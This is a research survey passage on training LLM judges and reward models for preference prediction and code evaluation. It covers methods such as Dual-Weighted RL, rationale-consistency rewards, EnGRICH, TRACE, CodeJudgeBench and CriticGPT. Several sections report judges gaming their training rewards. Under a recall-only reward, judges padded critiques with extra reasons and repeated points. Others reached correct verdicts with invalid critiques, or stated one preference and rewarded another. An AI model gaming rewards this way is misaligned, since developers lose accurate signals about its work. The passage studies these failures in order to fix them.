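Feng, He and colleagues attribute the weak results to the reward of 0 or 1, which treats judging as ordinary text generation and discards the structure of the Bradley-Terry model. In their alternative, Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning, they use that model to derive how the critiques should change.

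The method uses the two-turn readout from the previous section, which scores an output by the probability of Yes after a critique. If P is the average of this probability over all the critiques the judge might write, the model's prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = P_A / (P_A + P_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of P as the score. Training raises the predicted probability of the choice people made. The gradient of the loss, which the optimiser uses to update the model, contains two weights.

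The misalignment weight applies to the whole pair:

misalignment weight = P_rejected / (P_chosen + P_rejected)

The weight is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong result. If P is 0.5 for the chosen output and 0.4 for the rejected one, the weight is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.44. If P were only 0.05 for the rejected output, the weight would be 0.09, because the model already has that pair right and has little left to learn from it.

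The conditional preference score applies to each critique of an output. It is the Yes probability that follows the critique, divided by the sum for all n critiques in the sample:

w_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n)

Suppose four critiques of the chosen output lead to Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives advantages of +0.20, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, and the misalignment weight of 0.44 scales all of them. Training makes the first two critiques more likely and the last two less likely. For the rejected output, the signs reverse, so the judge learns to avoid critiques that made a worse output look good.

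In each round of training, the optimiser first adjusts the rating, which is the probability of Yes after a given critique. It then recomputes both weights and adjusts the critiques. The order matters because the ratings supply the reward for the critiques, and changing both at once would make that reward unstable.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 70.5% on helpfulness and harmlessness (1.3 points above a plain Bradley-Terry model), 61.4% on instruction following (2.7 points above) and 81.6% on mathematics (4.4 points above). The 1.3-point gain amounts to 13 pairs out of 1,000 and could be chance. Across four base models, the largest gains over all the alternatives were 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on instruction following and 9.1 on mathematics. The clearest improvement is therefore in finding errors, because the mathematics pairs come from correct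 and incorrect solutions rather than human votes.

Most of the benefit depends on the misalignment weight. When it was removed, the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and 58.5% on instruction following, in addition to its large loss on mathematics. Without the weight, training pushed every chosen output up and every rejected one down equally, even in pairs the model already judged correctly.

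The method grades critiques much more finely than a reward of 0 or 1, and it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. But the reward is still based entirely on which output won. If the critique that led to the 0.9 praised the chosen output for something irrelevant, it would still get the largest boost of the four critiques.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that guesses at random between two outputs earns the full verdict reward half the time. If a judge finds the real difference on half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it gives the right verdict on 75% of pairs, and a third of its rewarded critiques end in a lucky guess. Mathematics problems rarely have this weakness, because faulty working is unlikely to produce the right number.

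Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict comes with a bad critique. They used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique's main arguments with the annotators'. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed this comparison 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. Some failed critiques may contain good reasons that the annotators didn't mention, so the figures probably overstate the share of bad critiques.

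*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such critiques. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. An expert preferred output B to output A and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The o3 critique covered three of the expert's points, but the o3-mini critique covered none. It praised B for its emojis and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length.

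Wang, Liu and colleagues measure rationale consistency, the average share of human reasons that a model's critiques cover. Each model lists a fixed number of reasons, and each can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. Although o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, it scored almost 50% lower.

Training on verdicts alone made the critiques worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one output without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. It seems the judge increasingly picked a winner first and then found something to praise in it.

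A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in the critiques. In a parallel run that also rewarded good reasons, the verdict reward followed almost the same curve as in the run without that reward. The extra reward therefore did little to improve agreement with the human choices in the training data, although it changed the critiques considerably.

### Scoring the overlap with human reasons

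To reward good reasons, developers need to measure how well a critique matches what a person wrote. The usual measure is F1, which combines two proportions:

precision = matching reasons / reasons in the critique

recall = matching reasons / reasons the person gave

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A language model extracts the reasons from the person's text and the critique, then matches them. If the person gave four reasons, the critique gives five, and three match, precision is 0.60 (3/5), recall is 0.75 (3/4) and F1 is 0.67.

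Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried recall alone as the reward. The judge learned to write too many reasons, which raised the reward but lowered the judge's accuracy on benchmarks. F1 discourages this because unmatched reasons reduce precision. Even with F1, the judge began repeating points late in training, and the team had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

They also found that the comparison with a human text was necessary. On a small sample of 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked only whether the critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it computed F1 on the main arguments against the human text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%.

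A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus λ if the critique's F1 score on the main arguments exceeds 0.5. A wrong verdict receives 0 and no bonus, because a critique that leads to one is almost always flawed. Malformed output receives −1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with no valid reason earns nothing. The score is average precision, which depends on the order of the reasons. If a person gave four reasons and the critique matches three of them in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. With the same three matches in positions 3, 4 and 5, it would be 0.36. The judge therefore does best by putting its most important reasons first. *R-Align* (2026) applies the same idea more strictly, giving a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts the critique as consistent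 with a reference.

Rewarding a judge for its reasons cannot replace rewarding it for its verdicts. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the verdict from the reward, their judge wrote critiques that supported one output and then chose the other.

With both parts in place, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above its level before training. Compared with verdict-only training, accuracy was 3.1 points higher on RM-Bench and 9.1 points higher on JudgeBench for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 2.2 and 6.3 points higher for a 30-billion-parameter judge. The labels in both benchmarks mainly record which answer is correct, so these gains don't show that the judges predict human taste better.

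Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their judges mostly against human preferences and found a smaller effect. The bonus for reasons raised their 7-billion-parameter judge's score on HelpSteer3 from 71.3% to 73.8%. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4% (the paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists). The critiques changed more visibly. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, up from 1,633, with more words like "unusable" and "incorrect" and fewer like "comprehensive" and "clear".

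### Extending human reasons to unexplained preferences

Human-written critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't have them. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on came with one. For the rest, they trained a separate scalar model to predict the reward from the text of the judge's critique. The judge's critiques change during training, so the researchers kept updating this model, which worked better than freezing it. In a test where half the pairs had human critiques, giving the bonus only on that half worked worse than giving no bonus at all, perhaps because the judge received inconsistent rewards.

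EnGRICH replaces the predicted score with a checklist. It trains on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs labeled only with a winner. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a short list of key points. A rubric generator then learns to write such a list from the prompt and the two outputs alone, so it also works on pairs without a human critique. A verifier then compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect (discussed but wrong).

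With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points on the list, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect point, it would have scored 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The formula covers only the points on the list, so a critique can add irrelevant or false remarks about anything else without lowering its score.

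The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong verdict gets 0 under this reward and the others compared in the table.

| Reward | Right verdict, all the human reasons | Right verdict, none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 1, if those reasons come first | 0 |
| *R-Align* | 1 | 0 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 1 + λ | 1 |
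| Li and colleagues | 1.5 | 1 |

The last two rewards still score a lucky guess much higher than a wrong verdict. In the sorting example, a critique that preferred A for being shorter would still get a positive advantage in EnGRICH, because half the group reached the wrong verdict. Training discourages such a critique only when most of the group has both the right verdict and better reasons. EnGRICH subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 give advantages of +0.125 for the first three critiques and −0.375 for the guess. The verdict-only reward would have scored all four the same, so the judge would have learned nothing from them.

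EnGRICH also uses groups in which every verdict is wrong. The judge receives one of its failed critiques, along with the key points and their labels but not the winner, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the revised critique replaces the old one, so the judge has one success in the group to learn from.

The rubric generator also keeps learning during training. On pairs with human critiques, it earns a reward when its key points rank the judge's critiques in the same order as the human-derived list does. On the other 48,000 pairs, which make up 80% of the data, it only has to score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Its key points for these pairs again depend partly on which response won, though the generator starts from what it learned from people.

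Li and colleagues trained two base models with each method and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the accuracy on HelpSteer3, whose labels are human majority votes.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | Gemma3-12B, average | Gemma3-12B, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 71.3 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 74.3 |
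| Verdict reward only | 65.9 | 75.2 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 74.5 | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| Natural-language feedback | 66.2 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 77.1 | 70.3 | 77.7 |

EnGRICH beats the verdict-only reward by about three points on average. On HelpSteer3 the gain is 1.9 points for both models, or roughly 24 pairs out of 1,250. The two earlier methods for rewarding reasons brought almost no benefit over the verdict-only reward, despite the gains reported in their own papers. The only improvement was 0.3 points on average, for natural-language feedback with Qwen. Rationale consistency showed no gain partly because it can use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Natural-language feedback had all 60,000 pairs, so its result is harder to attribute to a lack of data. However, Li and colleagues ran their own versions of both methods, which may have affected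 the results.

Rewarding the judge for key points also brought its critiques closer to human ones. Li and colleagues compared the Gemma-based EnGRICH judge with a version that had no such reward. With the reward, the share of correct verdicts that had an unreliable critique (an F1 of 0.5 or less on the main arguments) fell from 25.8% to 17.1%. On pairs where every model in the comparison chose correctly, F1 over all the reasons rose from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100, which is still low. A critique with six reasons would score 20 if only one of them matched one of a person's four. The judge often seems to find the decisive reason but add others that the annotator never mentioned.

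The benefit depends on extending the human reasons to the pairs that lack them. When the team restricted the rewards for reasons and the guided revisions to the 12,000 explained pairs, the Gemma judge's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with the verdict-only reward. Freezing the rubric generator after its initial training gave an even lower average, 66.7%, so an outdated checklist can be worse than none.

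About a fifth of the human critiques in EnGRICH's training data concern code. When other models used a judge's critiques to revise their solutions to 164 programming problems, EnGRICH brought larger gains than the verdict-only reward or the two earlier methods. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate its verdicts are on code alone. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' work, adding human reasons to the reward raised accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs from 77.8% to 82.2% for the smaller judge and from 81.3% to 84.4% for the larger one. Those pairs test whether a judge can tell working code from code with an error, which is only part of what developers consider when they choose between two programs.

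## Judging code as developers read it

Developers' own choices test a judge more directly than unit tests do. Mittal and colleagues compared the verdicts of 13 judges with developers' choices from three existing collections. Their framework, TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation), also estimates how much weight developers and judges give to qualities such as clarity or error handling.

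### Votes from three kinds of work

The code completions come from Copilot Arena, an extension for the editor VSCode that suggests two ways to continue the code at the cursor and lets the developer insert one. The edits come from EDIT-Bench, where a developer highlights some code, writes an instruction and picks one of two rewrites. The chat answers come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies. TRACE uses about 500 pairs from each. The two candidates differ by a median of 5 lines for completions, 9 for edits and 123 for chat.

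Mittal and colleagues kept only the completions where the developer chose the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the other. A judge that always picked the second suggestion would get every pair right, so the team showed each pair in both orders.

Eleven of TRACE's 13 judges write text, and they are prompted to give a short explanation before the verdict. None of them gives a verdict without explaining first, so TRACE can't measure what the explanation adds. It does compare models trained to reason at length, other general-purpose models, models trained specifically as judges, and two small reward models that return only a number. Each cell of the table gives position-consistent accuracy on the left and plain accuracy on the right, in percent.

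| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (long reasoning) | 62.7 / 54.2 | 53.4 / 40.8 | 62.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini (long reasoning) | 62.2 / 51.4 | 53.8 / 41.6 | 65.6 / 57.6 |
| o3-mini (long reasoning) | 57.5 / 46.6 | 53.2 / 36.6 | 66.3 / 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (long reasoning) | 65.7 / 41.0 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (general) | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
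| GPT-4o (general) | 53.8 / 38.6 | 54.1 / 34.6 | 63.6 / 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 62.0 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 27.8 |
| Selene 1, 70B (trained judge) | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 |
| Skywork Critic, 70B (trained judge) | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 |
| PairRM (scalar) | 50.6 / 50.6 | 47.0 / 47.0 | 51.8 / 51.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (scalar) | 60.8 / 60.8 | 45.8 / 45.8 | 53.4 / 53.4 |

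Position-consistent accuracy counts only the pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. By this measure, the best judges scored 68.1% on completions, 67.4% on chat and 56.1% on edits, where chance is 50%. Plain accuracy is much lower because it counts a verdict that flips with the order as an error. The percentages are consistent with Claude Sonnet 4 being right in both orders on 278 of 500 completions (55.6% plain accuracy) and giving the same verdict in both orders on 408 (278 of 408 is 68.1%). Chance for plain accuracy is about 25%, so even 40% is better than guessing.

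The two measures can rank judges very differently. Selene 1 has the highest position-consistent accuracy on chat, but it gave a consistent verdict on only 181 of the 500 pairs and was right on 122 of them. GPT-5 mini gave a consistent verdict on 439 pairs and was right on 288, which makes it more useful for training a policy.

Giving half credit when a judge has no consistent verdict on a pair makes the comparison fairer, because chance is then 50% for every judge. Under that rule, the best results are 64.8% on completions (Claude Sonnet 4), 53.5% on edits (Skywork Critic) and 63.7% on chat (GPT-5 mini). Training for long reasoning brings little visible benefit. On chat, GPT-5 gets 60.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model without that training, gets 57.0%. On completions, DeepSeek-R1 gets 59.8% and Llama gets 59.0%.

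In the table, GRM-Gemma's 60.8% on completions combines 54.6% on prompts that fit its context window with 100% on longer prompts, which the team had to cut short. A model shouldn't judge better with part of the text missing, so the 54.6% is the safer figure. Perhaps the cut removed both candidates, leaving tied scores that the software settled in favour of the second candidate, which was always the developer's choice in this set. Selene 1 did worse on the cut prompts, with a plain accuracy of 47.3% on completions that fit and 18.2% on those that didn't, so some of the weaker judges' errors probably reflect missing context.

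The results for edits are close to noise and give no good evidence that a judge can predict which edit a developer will choose. Both scalar models score below 50%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points on 500 pairs. Skywork Critic's 56.1% comes from 285 consistent verdicts, which gives a range of roughly 50% to 62%, and it is the best score of 11 judges, so some luck is likely. The paper also gives two different plain accuracies for GPT-5 mini on edits, 41.6% in the main results and 32.0% in a comparison with other benchmarks.

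### How far ahead people are

Mittal and colleagues report that the best judges trail human agreement by 12 to 23 points. The human figure comes from three engineers' majority votes on only 30 pairs per collection. The table shows the human results, with 95% intervals, beside the best judge's results under each way of treating flipped verdicts.

| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three engineers | 83.3 (66 to 93) | 66.7 (49 to 81) | 70.0 (52 to 83) |
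| Best judge, flipped pairs dropped | 68.1 | 56.1 | 67.4 |
| Best judge, half credit | 64.8 | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Best judge, flips as errors | 60.8 | 47.0 | 57.6 |

The reported range of 12 to 23 points comes from the bottom row, where the scoring is harshest on judges that write text. It also includes GRM-Gemma's doubtful 60.8%. With half credit, the gaps are 18.5 points on completions (margin of error about 14), 13.2 on edits (about 17) and 6.3 on chat (about 17), so only the gap on completions is statistically clear.

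For edits, the engineers' own result is consistent with chance. The original developer knew the project and the purpose of the change, but the engineers saw only the instruction and the file. A judge also lacks the developer's knowledge, and a longer critique can't supply it.

### What judges weigh differently

To explain the disagreements, TRACE first builds a rubric for each kind of work. GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs and lists how the candidates differ, covering 90 pairs over three passes. Three engineers also write down why they preferred one candidate in each of 30 pairs, and a language model turns their reasons into general criteria. TRACE then merges both lists into ten criteria per collection.

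GPT-5.1 then compares the candidates on each criterion. It gives −1 if candidate A does better, 1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The team resets the score to 0 if swapping the candidates' order changes it. The scores from two complete runs had a correlation of 0.91.

Next, the team fits a logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's. Leaving out any constant term, the model is

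P(B preferred) = σ(β_1 · s_1 + β_2 · s_2 + … + β_10 · s_10)

Here s_i is the score on criterion i, and β_i is its regression weight. If a judge's weight is larger than the developers', the judge overweights that criterion. For clear, detailed explanations in chat, GPT-5's weight is 0.355 larger, so a better explanation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.43 (e^0.355) times as much with GPT-5 as with developers.

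The team counts a difference as significant when the 95% interval around the judge's weight excludes the developers' weight. It finds 35 such differences: 16 for completions, 13 for chat and 6 for edits. The test is lenient because about 20 of the 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria) would pass by chance even if the developers' weights were known exactly. Those weights are estimated from the same 500 or so pairs, and an error in one would shift the comparison for every judge in the same direction. Agreement among several judges is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

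With that caution, the clearest pattern is in completions. Five judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, underweight explicit and clear code, by 0.50 to 0.92. Four judges, also including both GPT-5 models, overweight whether the code matches the expected behaviour, by 0.52 to 0.69. In one pair, the task is to write a function that counts, for each day, the consecutive earlier days on which a stock's price was no higher. One candidate handles every day in a single loop, while the other writes out the first day as a separate case. The developer chose the version with the separate case, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the single loop.

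In chat, GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic all give explanations of the code more weight than developers do, by 0.28 to 0.36. Mittal and colleagues summarize this as judges favouring longer explanations and developers shorter ones, but the criterion concerns clear and detailed explanation, so it doesn't separate length from content. Three judges also underweight detail specific to the user's problem, by 0.63 to 0.74. These differences suggest that a policy trained with such a judge would learn to explain more and adapt less to the problem.

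The judges' biases differ, however. For edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama underweight clarity, but Skywork Critic overweights it by 0.49. In chat, Prometheus 2, another trained judge, overweights completeness by 0.94 relative to developers, while Llama underweights it by 0.61. A correction that helps one judge could therefore make another worse.

### Telling working code from broken code

Judges do much better when asked which program works. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from programming-competition problems. For code generation and code repair, only one candidate in each pair passes every test. For test generation, only one gives the correct expected output for its input. The judge can't run any code. General-purpose models are prompted to write their own solution first and then compare the candidates with it. The reported accuracy is averaged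 over both orders of the candidates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1% over the three tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 79.9%. Jiang and colleagues call these "thinking" models because they produce a long chain of thought in which they can check and revise their work. Models not trained to do this stayed below 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59.1%, and Self-Taught-70B, which was trained as a judge, reached 56.4%. Qwen3-8B, a thinking model with only 8 billion parameters, got 65.6%. AceCodeRM-32B, a scalar reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code, got 55.3%.

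The non-thinking judges also write a rationale before the verdict, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of writing one. Thinking models are also mostly newer and stronger in other ways. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids those other differences by switching reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, and it too finds the largest gains in mathematics and coding.

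Training a thinking model specifically to judge did not help. With 14 billion parameters, RM-R1, which learned from verdict rewards, scored 63.1%, compared with 64.7% for the model it started from. With 32 billion, it scored 62.6%, compared with 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little code and too much general human preference. If so, training a judge on what people like can weaken its ability to find errors.

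Even the strongest judges miss subtle bugs. On code generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.9% on easy pairs to 62.2% on hard ones. Some of that drop is automatic, because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many top judges failed. Selecting from several solutions is harder. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to prefer a correct solution to every incorrect one in a set of five, it succeeded 81.9% of the time with solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 42.5% with its own.

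Pairwise prompts worked better than pointwise ones, mainly because of ties. When QwQ-32B, a thinking model, scored each solution from 1 to 5, it gave the correct one the higher score on 46.1% of code-generation pairs, the lower score on 7.3% and the same score on 46.6%. Counting each tie as half correct, its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 76.9% for its pairwise verdicts. When its scores differed, they were right 86% of the time. Jiang and colleagues used the printed scores, so a finer measure, such as the expected score, might recover some of the difference. Breaking ties wouldn't fix the pointwise errors of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, though, because it gave the wrong solution the higher score more often than the right one (31.5% of pairs against 21.1%).

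The judges also used text that doesn't affect whether a program runs. Across 12 judges, average accuracy was 69.3% with comments removed, 70.3% with comments and 71.4% with the model's whole answer. An explanation can reveal a faulty method, but it can also make bad code sound convincing. Wording elsewhere in the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test generation from 77.5% to 62.5% by adding a distracting cue.

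### The same judges on both questions

Claude Sonnet 4 and Skywork Critic appear in both TRACE and *CodeJudgeBench*, so their results show how far skill at judging correctness carries over to predicting developers' choices. Throughout the table, a verdict that flips gets half credit.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Skywork Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct | 79.9 | 56.0 |
| Which completion the developer chose | 64.8 | 60.2 |
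| Which chat answer the user chose | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Which edit the developer chose | 52.9 | 53.5 |

Claude's 24-point lead on correctness shrinks to 5 points on completions and 2 on chat, and disappears on edits. Noisy individual votes make some of this shrinkage unavoidable, and the prompts and candidates also differ. But Skywork Critic, which is barely better than chance at finding the correct program, predicts developers' choices nearly as well as Claude. Its predictions must depend on something other than correctness, such as style or presentation.

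Developers often choose between two candidates that both work, or that both fail in ways they haven't noticed yet. Tracing an algorithm step by step is then of little use, and the choice depends on readability, fit with the surrounding file and personal habit. A single accuracy figure for code doesn't show which aspects a judge is good at assessing, and benchmarks have begun to measure them separately. *Themis* (2026) scores reward models on functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, in eight programming languages.

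### Critics trained to find bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early model that writes critiques of code, to help people evaluate code rather than to produce a reward. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) started from a model in the GPT-4 family. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well with it.

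The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the team's automated evaluations. Later methods get the same kind of definite check by comparing a critique with a person's written reasons.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 62.8% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made itself. The paper gives a 69% interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the second figure, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about 58% to 67%. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they made fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

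CriticGPT also invented problems, and it did so much more often than people. In one example it correctly warned that a check on file paths was insecure, then objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything more. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. To control this trade-off, the team sampled 28 critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

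reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favours thoroughness over accuracy. Critiques that people edited from CriticGPT's drafts were about as comprehensive as the model's own, but had fewer invented problems and nitpicks.

In another experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed the tests. The contractors had to decide within 20 minutes, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find pairs this difficult, and a single critique usually missed the bug.

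OpenAI's later code reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company explains that it accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check, saves an hour if it is correct and wastes another 20 minutes if it is wrong. It is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which roughly indicates how often they found a comment worth acting on.

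Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the reward models that train code generators. They argue that more false alarms are acceptable in a reward model, which may also have extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer has to guess what the developer intended. A critic that developers like may therefore be too lenient for training, and a strict training judge may annoy developers with its comments.

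### When both versions work

Some later studies test judges newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) removed correctness as a factor. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one respect: commenting, division into functions, computational complexity or readability. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

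The experts disagreed almost as much as random raters would. Two people choosing uniformly at random among the six ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts differed by 1.74 overall, by 1.49 on readability and by 1.93 on commenting. A judge without information about the individual expert therefore has very little basis for predicting that expert's preference, at least on commenting.

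Mokhova and colleagues gave the same task to five models. GPT-5 mini used the scale much as the experts did, but its ratings were 1.85 points away from the experts' average on a typical pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer, at 1.49, although the spread of its ratings was less like theirs. The human figure compares two individuals, while the model's figure measures distance from an average, which is usually smaller, so the 1.49 doesn't mean Claude agrees with experts better than they agree with each other.

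The team also asked each model to state which style it preferred, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then to choose between two programs. The stated preference matched the choice only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some mismatches come from order effects, since Claude kept its choice in only 35% of cases after the programs swapped positions. This suggests that a reasoning judge can endorse one style in its critique and reward the other in its verdict.

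GPT-5 mini's written reasons had similar problems. The team examined 20 pairs on which the model disagreed with at least one expert about complexity. It sometimes chose the slower program because the code looked simpler, or cited comments and readability when the question was about efficiency. In other cases both answers were reasonable, because the model's answer fit the average case while the expert may have considered the worst case.

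Newer judges look far stronger when the outputs differ widely in quality. On 200 web coding samples, *WebCompass* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 to 0.96, at a cost of $4.66 per sample. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.76 to 0.81 for $1.02. This test is easier than predicting which of two similar programs a developer will keep, because a judge can reach a high correlation just by scoring good pages well and bad ones poorly.

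## Judging programs by what they display and do

People judge a web page or a game by opening it and trying it out. A judge that reads only the source code has to work out what the browser will draw and what each click will do. A misspelled element name can stop a button from working even when the code around it looks fine. Diagrams and charts are harder still to judge from source, because the code often lists only boxes, arrows or numbers, and a drawing library sets the layout.

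Developers can instead run the program and give the judge a record of what happened. Logs show whether the program ran and what it printed. A screenshot shows how it looked at one moment, usually just after loading. An interaction trace records a series of actions, such as clicks and key presses, with a screenshot after each, so it can reveal a filter that has no effect or a game character that falls through the floor. Traces take the most work to make, since a person or a model usually has to decide where to click.

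### Votes on running programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people who could run the code. Its website sent each request to two anonymous models, ran both programs and displayed the results side by side once both had finished, so that a faster model gained no advantage. Users could operate the programs and edit the code before voting. The site recorded 14,123 conversations with ten models over five months of 2025. The team kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code ran.

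BigCodeReward, the benchmark built from these votes, lets judges answer A, B or tie. Pairs that users marked as "both bad" count as ties. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random four-fifths of the votes contained 45.0% for A, 43.4% for B and 11.6% ties, so a judge that always answers A would score 45%.

Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on these pairs, with and without execution results such as logs, plots and screenshots. Each cell of the table gives a judge's accuracy in percent, first without the execution results and then with them.

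| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 61.6 / 65.8 | 57.7 / 65.0 | 59.1 / 62.4 | 60.0 / 42.9 |
| Games | 58.8 / 68.8 | 57.3 / 65.4 | 58.1 / 66.2 | 60.0 / 47.0 |
| Creative coding | 67.1 / 71.6 | 67.1 / 72.1 | 64.5 / 67.4 | 65.5 / 45.0 |
| Diagrams | 56.4 / 76.5 | 55.7 / 69.8 | 55.0 / 71.8 | 49.7 / 39.2 |
| Scientific computing | 57.4 / 63.7 | 53.3 / 63.0 | 52.7 / 59.9 | 54.8 / 46.6 |
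| Problem solving | 52.2 / 63.1 | 43.8 / 57.5 | 52.0 / 57.9 | 50.7 / 54.5 |
| Overall | 58.7 / 66.2 | 54.6 / 63.8 | 56.7 / 62.3 | 57.3 / 46.8 |

Execution results helped 13 of the 15 judges, all but the two InternVL3 models. With these results, the larger InternVL3 model scored barely higher than it would have by always answering A. It did improve on problem solving, where the results are mostly printed text, so it probably has trouble with the images.

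Across the other 13 judges, the average gain was 13.7 points on diagrams, 6.9 on scientific computing, 6.8 on problem solving, 5.4 on games, 3.4 on web design and 2.9 on creative coding. The paper's text describes the gains on problem solving as small, which doesn't match its table. The diagram scores are consistent with a set of only 149 pairs, so any one judge's result is uncertain, but all 13 improved there. The gain on web design may be small because the judges saw only the initial screenshot, which shows the layout but not what happens after a click.

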